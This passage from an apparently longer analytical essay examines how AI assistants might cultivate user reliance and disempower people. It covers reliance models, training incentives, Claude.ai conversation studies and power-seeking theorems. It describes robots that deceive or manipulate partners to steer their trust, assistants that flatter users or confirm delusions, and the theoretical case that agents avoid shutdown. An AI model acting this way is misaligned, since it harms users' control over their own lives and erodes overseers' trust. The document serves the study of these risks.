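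Resetting reliance to a low level at regular intervals can remove the incentive to cultivate it. At γ = 0.95, a cultivating message at the start of a 15-round session returns 0.097, slightly less than the 0.1 the assistant gives up to send it. In a 16-round session the message returns 0.102, so the best policy is to send one, which raises reliance to only 1%. In a 30-round session the assistant would send 12, and reliance would reach 11%. In sessions of 11 rounds or fewer, even the most patient assistant would gain nothing from cultivation.

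Removing the incentive doesn't limit how much influence an assistant could gain within a session if it tried. An assistant that built reliance ten times as fast could bring a new user to 77% reliance in 15 rounds. A user who already trusts the assistant starts with a high ε.

Resets have a more basic problem. Oberman describes them as memory wipes, but ε describes the driver's habits, and deleting the assistant's memory doesn't change those. She will probably open the app the next morning and follow it as before. Her reliance would fall if she stopped using the assistant for a while. But if the habit fades by 5% a round, her reliance would take 44 rounds to fall from 0.47 to below 0.05, and she would have no help during that time.

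Developers might get the main benefit of a reset more easily by scoring each session separately in training. Her habit would persist, but the assistant would get no reward in one session from reliance it had built in another. *MONA* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which training considers only the reward for the current step. The system still gets some foresight, because that reward reflects an overseer's judgment of where the step is likely to lead. In Oberman's terms, this sets γ to zero, so cultivation is never worthwhile if it reduces approval at all.

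Keeping an agent's horizon short during training can be harder than it sounds. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which an agent could accept a lower reward now to make its next round better, much as Oberman's assistant does. They set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should have ignored the next round. But when they added an outer process that repeatedly replaced the worst learners with copies of the best, agents could learn to invest in the future anyway, because those that did scored higher and survived. A company does something similar when it tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the most loyal users after three months.

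The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that none stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it had made there. This worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender. For the translator, rotation would be like having a different assistant every day.

### Problems with the assumptions

Safeguards that shorten the horizon work only if c is positive. If flattery pleases people immediately, an assistant that optimizes only for the present will flatter them, however short the session is. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports month-long trials in which people at first rated chatbots that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging than ones that avoided it, but over the month rated them no more helpful. The sign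 of c may therefore depend on whether developers ask users how engaging the assistant is or how helpful it is. Oberman also assumes, through the bonus α, that reliant users rate the same answer more highly.

Reliance in the model also does not depend on how good the advice is. This doesn't fit the example of the driver, who stopped checking the directions because they were usually right. If plain answers also build reliance, then reliance will grow even without cultivating messages, and removing the incentive to cultivate it won't stop that growth.

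The same assumption often overstates the loss of power. The calculation of her guarantee holds ε fixed, so a driver who follows 47% of the advice keeps following 47% of it after the assistant starts sending her into lakes. Over the long run she loses about 9.5 of a possible 20. If she halved her reliance after every bad round, she would lose less than 1. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes more realistic users, who can answer alone, accept the advice or check it, and who learn from experience and from watching their colleagues. Oberman's guarantee is most informative about harms that the user would not notice, such as a route that is always four minutes slower than the best one.

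In the model, the driver either obeys the advice or ignores it. A real driver told to turn left might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that being able to reason like this cannot lower her guarantee, because she could always disregard what she heard. This ability makes no difference at ε = 1, where she never carries out a plan of her own. It is not known whether the guarantee still falls steadily between ε = 0 and ε = 1. Reasoning also gives a dishonest assistant a second way to mislead her, since a false report of a closed road would affect even the trips she plans herself.

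Oberman assumes that the driver could navigate as well after ten years with the assistant as on the day she installed it. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, let skill fade. In their model, θ is the person's skill, θₐ is the AI's, and p is the share of tasks she delegates:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

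Practice improves the user's skill and delegation erodes it, and Δ sets how strong the erosion is. She delegates more whenever the AI does the task better than she does, and κ sets how quickly she adjusts. She ends up in one of two stable states, either fully skilled and delegating nothing or unskilled and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which. A better AI makes the unskilled outcome more likely. Nobody in this model is seeking approval or influence, so fixing the AI's incentives would not prevent the loss of skill.

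Oberman writes that neither a cap nor a reset would limit the damage from fading skills, which seems too pessimistic about caps. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a person who always delegates a fixed share p of tasks ends up with skill (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, her skill settles at 0.54 if she delegates 30% of tasks and at 0.11 if she delegates 80%. A cap on delegation would therefore keep her skill from falling below a certain level, although that level is fairly low.

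The pessimism about resets is easier to defend. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) models skill and reliance together and finds that a trained person's skill collapses once a tool is available more than 87% of the time, and recovers only when availability drops below 38%. Those percentages depend on parameters Krakauer chose, but part of the model rests on real skill-decay studies, and a curve fitted to them gives unused cognitive skills a half-life of about 48 days. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) adds evidence that people who have had AI help do worse on their own afterwards. After a week off from the assistant, a driver may be willing to choose a route again but have forgotten the roads.

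Like the original assistance game, the model doesn't account for changes in the person's goals, and Oberman measures every loss by what the person wanted at the start.

### If the assistant serves the user

Approval is a poor stand-in for a person's interests, and Oberman confirms that the incentive disappears without the approval bonus, since the assistant then gets nothing for its investment. But an assistant that cares only about the driver's journey can have a similar bonus. If she saves two minutes whenever she follows its directions, her average saving is 2ε minutes a trip, which has the same form as αε.

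The same threshold then applies, with α as the advantage of the advice over her own judgment and c as the loss a cultivating message causes her. If such a message makes one trip 12 seconds slower and η is still 0.01, the threshold is again 0.909. A loyal assistant therefore has a reason to build reliance wherever its judgment is better than hers. It has no reason to do so where their judgments are equally good, and it should try to reduce her reliance where its judgment is worse.

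Work on robots that share their human partner's goal fits this extension well, though the extension is not in Oberman's paper. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot and could step in whenever they didn't trust it. A robot that planned around their trust moved the plastic bottles first and left the wine glass until later. People intervened on the glass less often with this robot than with one that went straight for the glass: 31% less among 201 people online, and 71% less among 20 people in the laboratory.

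Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. If the person seemed too trusting, the robot's best plan was to fail with the bottles on purpose, so that she would take over before it reached the glass. The team scored higher with this plan than when the robot maximised her trust. A robot that shares her goal therefore has a reason to control how much she relies on it, but no reason to seek unlimited reliance. In this case, it would control her reliance by deceiving her.

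An assistant's best policy also depends on what the person does when she distrusts it. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that advises a partner on whether to wear protective gear while they search buildings. If a distrustful partner does the opposite of what the robot advises, the robot's best policy can be to give bad advice deliberately to lower her trust further, then steer her by recommending the opposite of what it wants her to do. If she ignores the advice instead, the robot stops manipulating her. It still prefers high trust, but only because it treats its own assessment of the danger as correct. When it treats the partner's information as correct instead, it prefers low trust. A loyal assistant that overestimates its own judgment will therefore build reliance it should not have.

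An assistant that serves the driver would also account for what she loses by relying on it. If knowing her city is worth two minutes a trip to her, her fading knowledge cancels out the time she saves, and the assistant should stop building reliance. But the assistant needs evidence that she values this knowledge, and she may not realise it herself until she has to navigate without her phone.

The guarantee is the same size whether or not the assistant is loyal. In the simple case, a driver who follows 90% of the assistant's advice can secure only a tenth of what she could secure alone, even if the advice is excellent, and checking messages one at a time won't reveal this. The smaller guarantee matters because the assistant may not stay loyal. The company could be sold, or an update could start favouring routes past its advertisers, and her habit of following its advice would carry over to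 the new version. Caps are harder to justify while the assistant is loyal, because she loses the two minutes on every trip where the cap stops it from guiding her.

Much of the deception in these examples comes from machines that cannot explain themselves. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not tell its partner that it was bad at handling glasses. A navigation assistant could tell the driver that it was right on 95 of her last 100 trips but on only six of ten in snow, so she could rely on it in clear weather and check it in snow. Being able to talk removes most of the need for deception, as it does for hiding information, and this favours the separable view. But sensible reliance in clear weather may still be very high, which would leave her as exposed to a bad update as a driver whom the assistant had flattered into relying on it.

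## Telling acceptable reliance from harmful reliance

A patient usually can't check her prescription, so she takes nearly all of her doctor's advice on trust, but few people would say her doctor controls her. Readers rely on encyclopedias in much the same way. If reliance isn't harmful in itself, a developer who wants to prevent harmful reliance needs a way to recognise it.

### Three tests from Claude's constitution

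One of the three tests in Anthropic's constitution for Claude is whether the person would endorse her reliance on reflection. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn to write it. The case changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for her. Having an assistant sort the translator's receipts easily passes the test, but having it write her degree essays probably fails, because she enrolled to learn.

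Another test is whether trust tracks reliability. Askell and colleagues accept that people will depend on AI for things they can't verify, as they depend on doctors and encyclopedias. They consider this healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust would change if it weren't. A reader can look up a mountain's height in an encyclopedia without measuring it herself, because if the encyclopedia began printing wrong heights, other readers would notice and she would probably hear about it. Licensing boards and second opinions do some of this checking for patients.

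An assistant's advice is harder for other people to check because much of it is private. Evaluators can test a model on standard questions, but they don't see the notes it keeps about the translator or the advice it bases on them. Knowing how often she follows its advice doesn't help much, because it doesn't show whether she follows it when it is correct. Suppose an assistant is right on 90 questions out of 100, and two people each accept 90 of its answers. One rejects ten answers at random, so on average she accepts nine of the ten mistakes. The other rejects exactly the ten mistakes.

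The remaining test concerns disclosure. Askell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or expects her to be upset if she found out. Developers can't easily observe whether a language model is comfortable, so the second part is more useful in practice. They can tell users what the assistant did and see whether the users mind. The translator would probably mind learning that her assistant saves its study reminders for moments when she feels guilty.

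An assistant can pass any two of these tests and fail the third. One that openly writes good essays for her fails on endorsement. If a tax adviser hides nothing and she values its help, but a fifth of its deductions are wrong and she never finds out, it fails on reliability. The assistant that sends guilt-inducing reminders may give sound advice that she is glad to rely on and still fail on disclosure.

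### Engagement and side effects in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says OpenAI intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a friend who cares about us is engaging. Both standards allow long conversations that do the user good, so someone has to judge which ones do. If the translator talks to a chatbot for two hours after failing an exam, we can't tell from the length of the conversation whether it helped. Users also can't verify OpenAI's commitment from the answers they get, because it is about how the company trains its models.

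OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a section that discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is at the "root" level, so nobody can override it in a conversation. Under Anthropic's endorsement test, an adult who has thought carefully and wants a chatbot as her main confidant could at least argue that she endorses her reliance on it. OpenAI's rule would still apply, whatever she wanted. A fixed rule will sometimes be patronising, but a model can't get around it by persuading the user to agree.

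OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, including subgoals and costs, much as a consultant works under a contract. It should also minimise irreversible side effects and tell the user about them. Neither principle is absolute, since the 2026 article describes weighing side effects against finishing the task quickly and well. An observer can often check whether an agent followed these principles by reading a log of its actions, but cannot check reflective endorsement this way. A weakness is that the user's agreement can be implicit, and in DelegationBench, people and models disagreed about how much a narrow request permits.

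Some side effects are changes in the user, which don't appear in a log of the agent's actions. If an agent writes all of a translator's client emails for a year, she may find it hard to write them herself again. To limit the damage from an assistant's errors, the October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) recommends, among other things, giving users the information they need to make their own decisions, but this helps only while users still make them.

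### Defining situational disempowerment

To find out how often assistants do this kind of harm, researchers need a definition that they can apply to conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are inauthentic, meaning that they don't reflect her own values;
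3. her actions are out of line with her values.

An interaction with an assistant disempowers a user to the extent that it makes his beliefs less accurate, his value judgments less his own, or his actions less consistent with his values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The assistant might convince him that the land is only scrub. He might know the facts but be pressured into putting economic needs first, which doesn't reflect what he really values. Or he might know both the facts and what matters to him but, short of time, submit a comment drafted by the assistant that misstates his position.

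On this definition, people can defer to an assistant or lose skills without being disempowered. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars after getting GPS. They focus on what happens to a person, so in their view a driver who can no longer find her own way isn't disempowered until the directions take her somewhere she doesn't want to go. In Oberman's reliance model, she has lost power even if the directions take her where she wants to go.

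The first condition is very broad because honest mistakes count. If an assistant misreads a timetable and the translator misses her train, it has slightly disempowered her. The second is hard to apply because a transcript rarely shows a person's values. The researchers therefore mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. A doctor has this potential in every consultation because she controls which medicines the patient can get and shapes what he understands about his health. Whether she disempowers him depends on whether she does what he would consider best.

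### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Anthropic employs two of the four researchers. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A conversation counted as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

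| What could be distorted | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. A service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

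Actual harm was much rarer than moderate or severe potential for it. Dividing one rate by the other gives signs of harm in about a tenth of the conversations that could have distorted beliefs, and in about a fiftieth of those that could have distorted actions. The true figures may be higher, because someone who regrets sending a message may never return to tell the chatbot. But regret is an imperfect sign of harm. A man may regret sending a love letter because it got a cold reply, even if it expressed his feelings well. Finding no distorted value judgments is weak evidence that there were none, because a person can drift from her own values without noticing.

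The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. Even a low error rate could also distort the count of severe cases, because they are rare. If the model had wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would account for about two thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

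The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, though the figure is closer to 9.5% in a chart in Anthropic's summary. The rate was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A person who mainly asks about her marriage therefore faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

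In the cases involving beliefs, the assistant usually agreed too readily with what the user already thought; it seldom made things up. In one group of conversations, it treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting the user. In another group, which concerned actions, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, and the assistant wrote complete messages with emojis and added instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. Users sent the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one.

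Users asked for most of this and rarely objected to what they got. Anthropic concludes that making its models less inclined to flatter and agree is necessary but won't be enough. Many of these people arrived wanting to hand over a decision, whereas in the reliance model the assistant builds up the user's dependence. Disempowerment potential was more common among users who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to the chatbot, dependent on it, or inclined to treat it as an authority. Severe vulnerability alone appeared in about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues think immediate safety should come before concerns about empowerment when someone is in an acute crisis.

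### The rise during 2025

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm became more common in the summer, then declined towards the end of the period.

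The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rise took several months, so the releases probably can't explain all of it. A shift towards personal topics can't either, because the rate also went up within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The increase could also come only from a change in which conversations users rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 500 are complaints about simple errors. If a better model halves the number of complaints, 750 rated conversations remain, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7% even though there are still 50 of them. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations, so the increase is a reason to keep measuring but not yet good evidence that newer models are worse for people.

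### What users and preference models approve of

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds received a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made distorted value judgments or acted against their values. The researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed low ratings, so the drop is weak evidence that people recognise the harm once they experience it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of those who acted on such beliefs went on believing them.

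These ratings cover whole conversations that took place, so we don't know how the same users would have rated more careful answers. They are also consistent with Naveed and Fain's finding that extra flattery didn't raise ratings, since an ordinary chatbot may already agree with people as much as they want.

Developers use preference models to train assistants, so Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one would favour disempowering answers. They generated 3,600 conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model marked the disempowering ones, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user had tried to hand over. The researchers took a random sample of N answers and picked the one the preference model scored highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation for answers the preference model scores highly.

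If half the possible answers to a prompt are disempowering, a preference model that always avoids them will pick one only when all N sampled answers are disempowering, which happens about 0.4% of the time for N = 8. A model that always favours them will pick one 99.6% of the time, and a model whose scores are unrelated to disempowerment will pick one 50% of the time. The real preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, behaved most like the last of these. Stronger optimisation did not much change the rate of disempowering answers.

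This is moderately reassuring, because raw user ratings would suggest a stronger push in the wrong direction. But developers still can't rely on ordinary training to remove the problem. The marking was unreliable too. In some cases, the model marked two answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy this marker might learn only to add the phrase.

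Sharma and colleagues describe HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 test by Sturgeon and colleagues, as a benchmark for how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. Such a benchmark can compare products before anyone uses them, which a study of Claude.ai conversations can't do. But it may face a related difficulty, because the same answer can affect people differently. A ready-made message is harmless for someone who needs two lines for a landlord, but less so for a man who hasn't written to his girlfriend unaided in a month.

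### When an assistant shapes the endorsement

A serious objection to the endorsement test is that an assistant that changes what a person believes can also change what he endorses. If it convinces a man that his family is spying on him, he will say on reflection that it helped him see the truth, and the more completely it has misled him, the more sincerely he will say so. Researchers have suggested detecting manipulation by asking for the user's approval both before and afterwards, but this won't always help, because many users with false beliefs came looking for confirmation and might have said yes both times.

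The best reply is that other people shape our reflection too. Parents, teachers and friends all influence what we later endorse, and if that made endorsement worthless, nobody could validly endorse anything. We can instead ask whether a person's approval would survive in conditions the assistant doesn't control, such as after she has spent time without it, talked to a friend, read sources it didn't choose, and learned how it had been influencing her. The translator's approval is good evidence if she still wants the study reminders after a month without them and after finding out how the assistant timed them, but it is little evidence if she approves only while she is using the assistant every day.

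Beliefs can also be checked against the facts, without relying on the user's approval. Whether the man's family is spying on him doesn't depend on what he thinks of his chatbot. The first part of Sharma and colleagues' definition and the requirement that trust track reliability therefore both catch cases that an endorsement test would miss.

The reply works less well for values. Suppose a year of encouragement from the assistant leaves the translator caring more about her career and less about her friends. She may not have any facts wrong, and the assistant may have hidden nothing from her. A month without the assistant might not bring her old priorities back, and it isn't obvious that it should. People who think the change was bad for her disagree with her morally, and none of these tests can settle that disagreement.

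Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users, as people do in their relationships. That would be easier than a month's break. But an assistant that runs its own check-ins chooses when and how to ask, and it could easily ask just after doing the translator a favour. It would be better for someone else to write the questions and set the dates.

### Feeling more capable

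*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study funded by Google, draws on 2025 visits to the homes and offices of 51 daily AI users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most often, participants reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A woman in Singapore who used chatbots to draft emails and prepare for meetings credited them with her faster career growth and higher pay. A parent used one to learn enough about autism to judge whether their son's clinicians were competent.

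Participants who felt these gains put up with serious failures. One business owner, Rhonda, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because it had helped her leave a religious cult. An American medical student laughed off an invented figure in a chatbot's investment advice, saying, "It isn't supposed to be reliable." Beacock and colleagues conclude that older theories, which hold that people use a machine because they trust it and trust it because it works, no longer explain how people behave with chatbots.

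People can keep using a source without believing it, so continued use doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea that trust should track reliability. One participant, a salesman, said he accepts the risk of an error when it is unlikely and would do him little harm, which is a sensible way to use an imperfect source. The medical student's case is more worrying because he said he had never trusted the chatbot, yet he noticed the invented figure only after a long exchange. Another participant, Lila, wasted time repeatedly revising her work emails because she assumed that anything ChatGPT wrote must be better than her own version.

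People with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela, who had several jobs and had recently lost a parent, used a chatbot in place of the best friend she used to turn to. She credited it with reversing her prediabetes, helping her leave her partner and getting an abusive manager fired. Sharma and colleagues' method might well have flagged some of these conversations, since Angela was vulnerable, attached to the chatbot and taking its advice about a relationship. Whether she gained or lost power depends on whether the chatbot described her partner and manager accurately, and whether she really wanted to leave the relationship. An interview or transcript can't establish either point.

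Controlled experiments give less support to the users' optimism. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025, by Luettgau and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who discussed a real interpersonal conflict with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. According to the paper's title, such AI also promotes dependence. A person could easily leave such a conversation feeling clearer and more in control, but be less likely to resolve the conflict.

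These results don't refute what Beacock and colleagues' participants said. The trials measured well-being, not the ability to get things done, and a chatbot could help with job applications without making anyone happier. The interviews also included only people who had chosen to use chatbots every day, so they probably left out many who had tried one and found it useless. But the trials do weaken the case that people who feel more capable are better off, and Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory.

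### When losing a skill matters

Several participants in those interviews worried that they were losing abilities. One, Travis, had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The experiments in which people did worse on their own after having AI help suggest he has some reason for concern. But people often give up skills without harm. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only when a person needs that skill to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

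The translator's ability to translate is such a skill, even if her assistant produces excellent drafts, because she needs it to judge them. If she spends two years only approving drafts, she may stop noticing clumsy sentences or wrong terms, and then she won't know to trust the assistant less if an update makes its drafts worse. Her reliance could pass the reliability test in the first year and fail it in the third, even if neither the assistant nor the share of its drafts she accepts had changed. Sorting receipts is different because she can pay an accountant to check them.

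A user may also need a skill when the assistant isn't available. The navigator with GPS is fine until the device breaks at sea, and a definition based on what has happened to him so far misses this risk. Oberman's measure is more useful here because it counts the exposure before anything goes wrong. How much the exposure matters depends on how likely the device is to fail and how quickly he could get help.

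As a modest precaution, the translator could do one page in twenty alone before looking at the assistant's draft, and then compare the two. If a page takes her an hour alone and 15 minutes with the assistant, this adds 45 minutes to every twenty pages. It gives her some practice and tests the assistant, though one page in twenty may be too little to keep her skill from fading. If she decides to leave translation after her degree and doesn't mind losing the skill, she could rely on the assistant completely under the endorsement test, as long as someone else could still tell her clients whether the translations were good.

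## The argument that helpful assistants will seek influence

Assistants have gained influence over their users because training rewarded flattery, or because a forbidden shortcut finished a job sooner. Developers could try to fix such faults one at a time. On the entangled view, new ones would keep appearing, because four things are true of an ordinary helpful assistant:

1. Its developers optimise it for helpfulness over many tasks and a long period.
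2. Influence over the user makes it more likely to succeed at those tasks.
3. Training finds ways to gain that influence and reinforces them.
4. Nothing in its objective charges it for the influence it takes.

If all four premises hold, we should expect the assistant to take influence that its user never granted, even though nobody wanted it to. A developer can defeat the argument by making any one premise false. In practice, though, the premises are matters of degree, and a developer may only be able to weaken them.

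### One bill or a year of invoices

Suppose a translator wants her assistant to pay an electricity bill. Approving the payment takes her eight seconds, as it did for the participants in Yan's experiment, while setting up a standing permission takes a minute. The permission wastes 52 seconds if she has only one bill, but saves her about six minutes over the year if she has an invoice to pay every week. The extra access becomes worthwhile simply because the job is longer.

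In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith says the system must care about results far enough ahead to gain the power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code has no time to break into other computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith thinks many of the jobs people want done are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful, but names some longer ones, such as growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. Helping someone through a three-year degree is also one of these longer jobs.

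The best objection is that an assistant can serve someone for years without being optimised for results over years. A plumber may look after the same house for a decade and be paid for each job. A developer could likewise score each task separately, so that training doesn't reward the assistant for getting a permission that only becomes useful a month later.

Scoring an assistant one evening at a time would weaken the argument a good deal, but customers want results that take years, and such an assistant would have little reason to learn how to plan a degree. A company that keeps whichever version has the most loyal users also goes back to rewarding effects over a longer period, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. Carlsmith adds that a long horizon could appear by accident, for example if a system trained to avoid harm came to count harm in the distant future.

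Short tasks don't rule out small oversteps. The agents in AuthorizationBench exceeded their permissions in runs meant to last five minutes at most. A short horizon does remove the reason to build up influence now for use much later.

### Why influence helps with almost any goal

The translator's assistant can't do anything she asks once she has switched it off, and it can usually do what she asks more reliably if it has more money, information and trust. This is instrumental convergence applied to one person's affairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". A coffee-fetching robot has a reason to stay switched on even if nobody programmed it to want to survive.

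Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this intuition into theorems. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A state gives the agent power if, starting there, it could do well under many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, V* is the highest discounted total the agent could collect from there, and E averages over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

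Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

The theorems concern what "most" reward functions favour, where "most" is defined by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is "off", with rewards of 1, 2 and 3. There are six ways to assign the rewards, and "off" gets the highest in only two of them. With 100 such states and 100 different rewards, "off" gets the highest in 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the shufflings that favour accepting shutdown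 never outnumber those that favour avoiding it, as long as other permanent states are available. They prove something similar for keeping options open, provided that the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

These results cover perfectly optimal agents in finite, fully visible worlds, though Turner (2022) extends them to a wide range of other decision procedures in a later thesis. A more important limit for an assistant is that the theorems are about power over an environment. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand whether agents that seek this kind of power tend to disempower others, which is the main question in the translator's case.

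### What the theorems leave out

A person may be unwilling to take something even if it would help her achieve her goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's own goals. Thorstad still wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An assistant might find a bank login useful for every task on its list but not take it, for the same sort of reason.

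Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would become a villain if the two numbers changed places, but it isn't luck that gave them the values they have. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions creates many more villainous shufflings without making a decent person more likely to commit either. Developers choose what they reward, so we learn little about the assistant they will get by counting reward functions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think one that gives no bad incentives may be hard to find.

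Thorstad illustrates the problem with a thought experiment that replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. Dreamland has more options than the rest of the world, so by the same counting, most reward functions favour going there. If we took that as a prediction, developers could make a dangerous agent harmless by telling it about Dreamland. If, as one might naturally reply, a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do, and it can't show that the agent would resist shutdown either.

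This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts. But much of Thorstad's paper is about whether AI systems would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, and the translator case requires far less power. An assistant that keeps one login or hides one invitation gives up very little else that it might value. The objection that few agents would go to extremes therefore hardly affects the argument about assistants. The objection that agents have other values does, because the argument then depends on whether the assistant values her control.

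In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a weaker claim about an agent that maximises expected utility. We know nothing about the agent's goals except that it isn't indifferent to everything. It has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes from there. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk to get there.

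Real choices seldom look like this. The bank login lets the assistant do more, but asking for it may make the translator suspicious enough to disconnect her inbox. The assistant would then gain some options and lose others. Tarsney proves that no general ranking by power can settle every such case.

The proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first kind lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better with the first kind, because it can avoid that outcome for certain rather than with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second, which gives it that outcome with probability 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without knowing how many of the outcomes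 the agent would accept, we can't say which kind of control it will prefer.

Tarsney allows an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since almost any goal is easier to reach for someone who can bring about nearly anything. He has superhuman AI in mind, but something similar could happen on a small scale in one person's life. If the translator has connected all her accounts and no longer checks any advice, her assistant is close to being able to decide how her week goes.

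Even then, its power need not reduce hers. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has absolute power over the order without taking any from the others. An assistant that always gave way to the translator could likewise hold all her passwords without reducing her power. Two parties compete for power when they want different things and neither will give way. The premise that influence helps is therefore fairly secure, but it doesn't show that an assistant will use its influence against her wishes.

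### Whether training teaches assistants to take it

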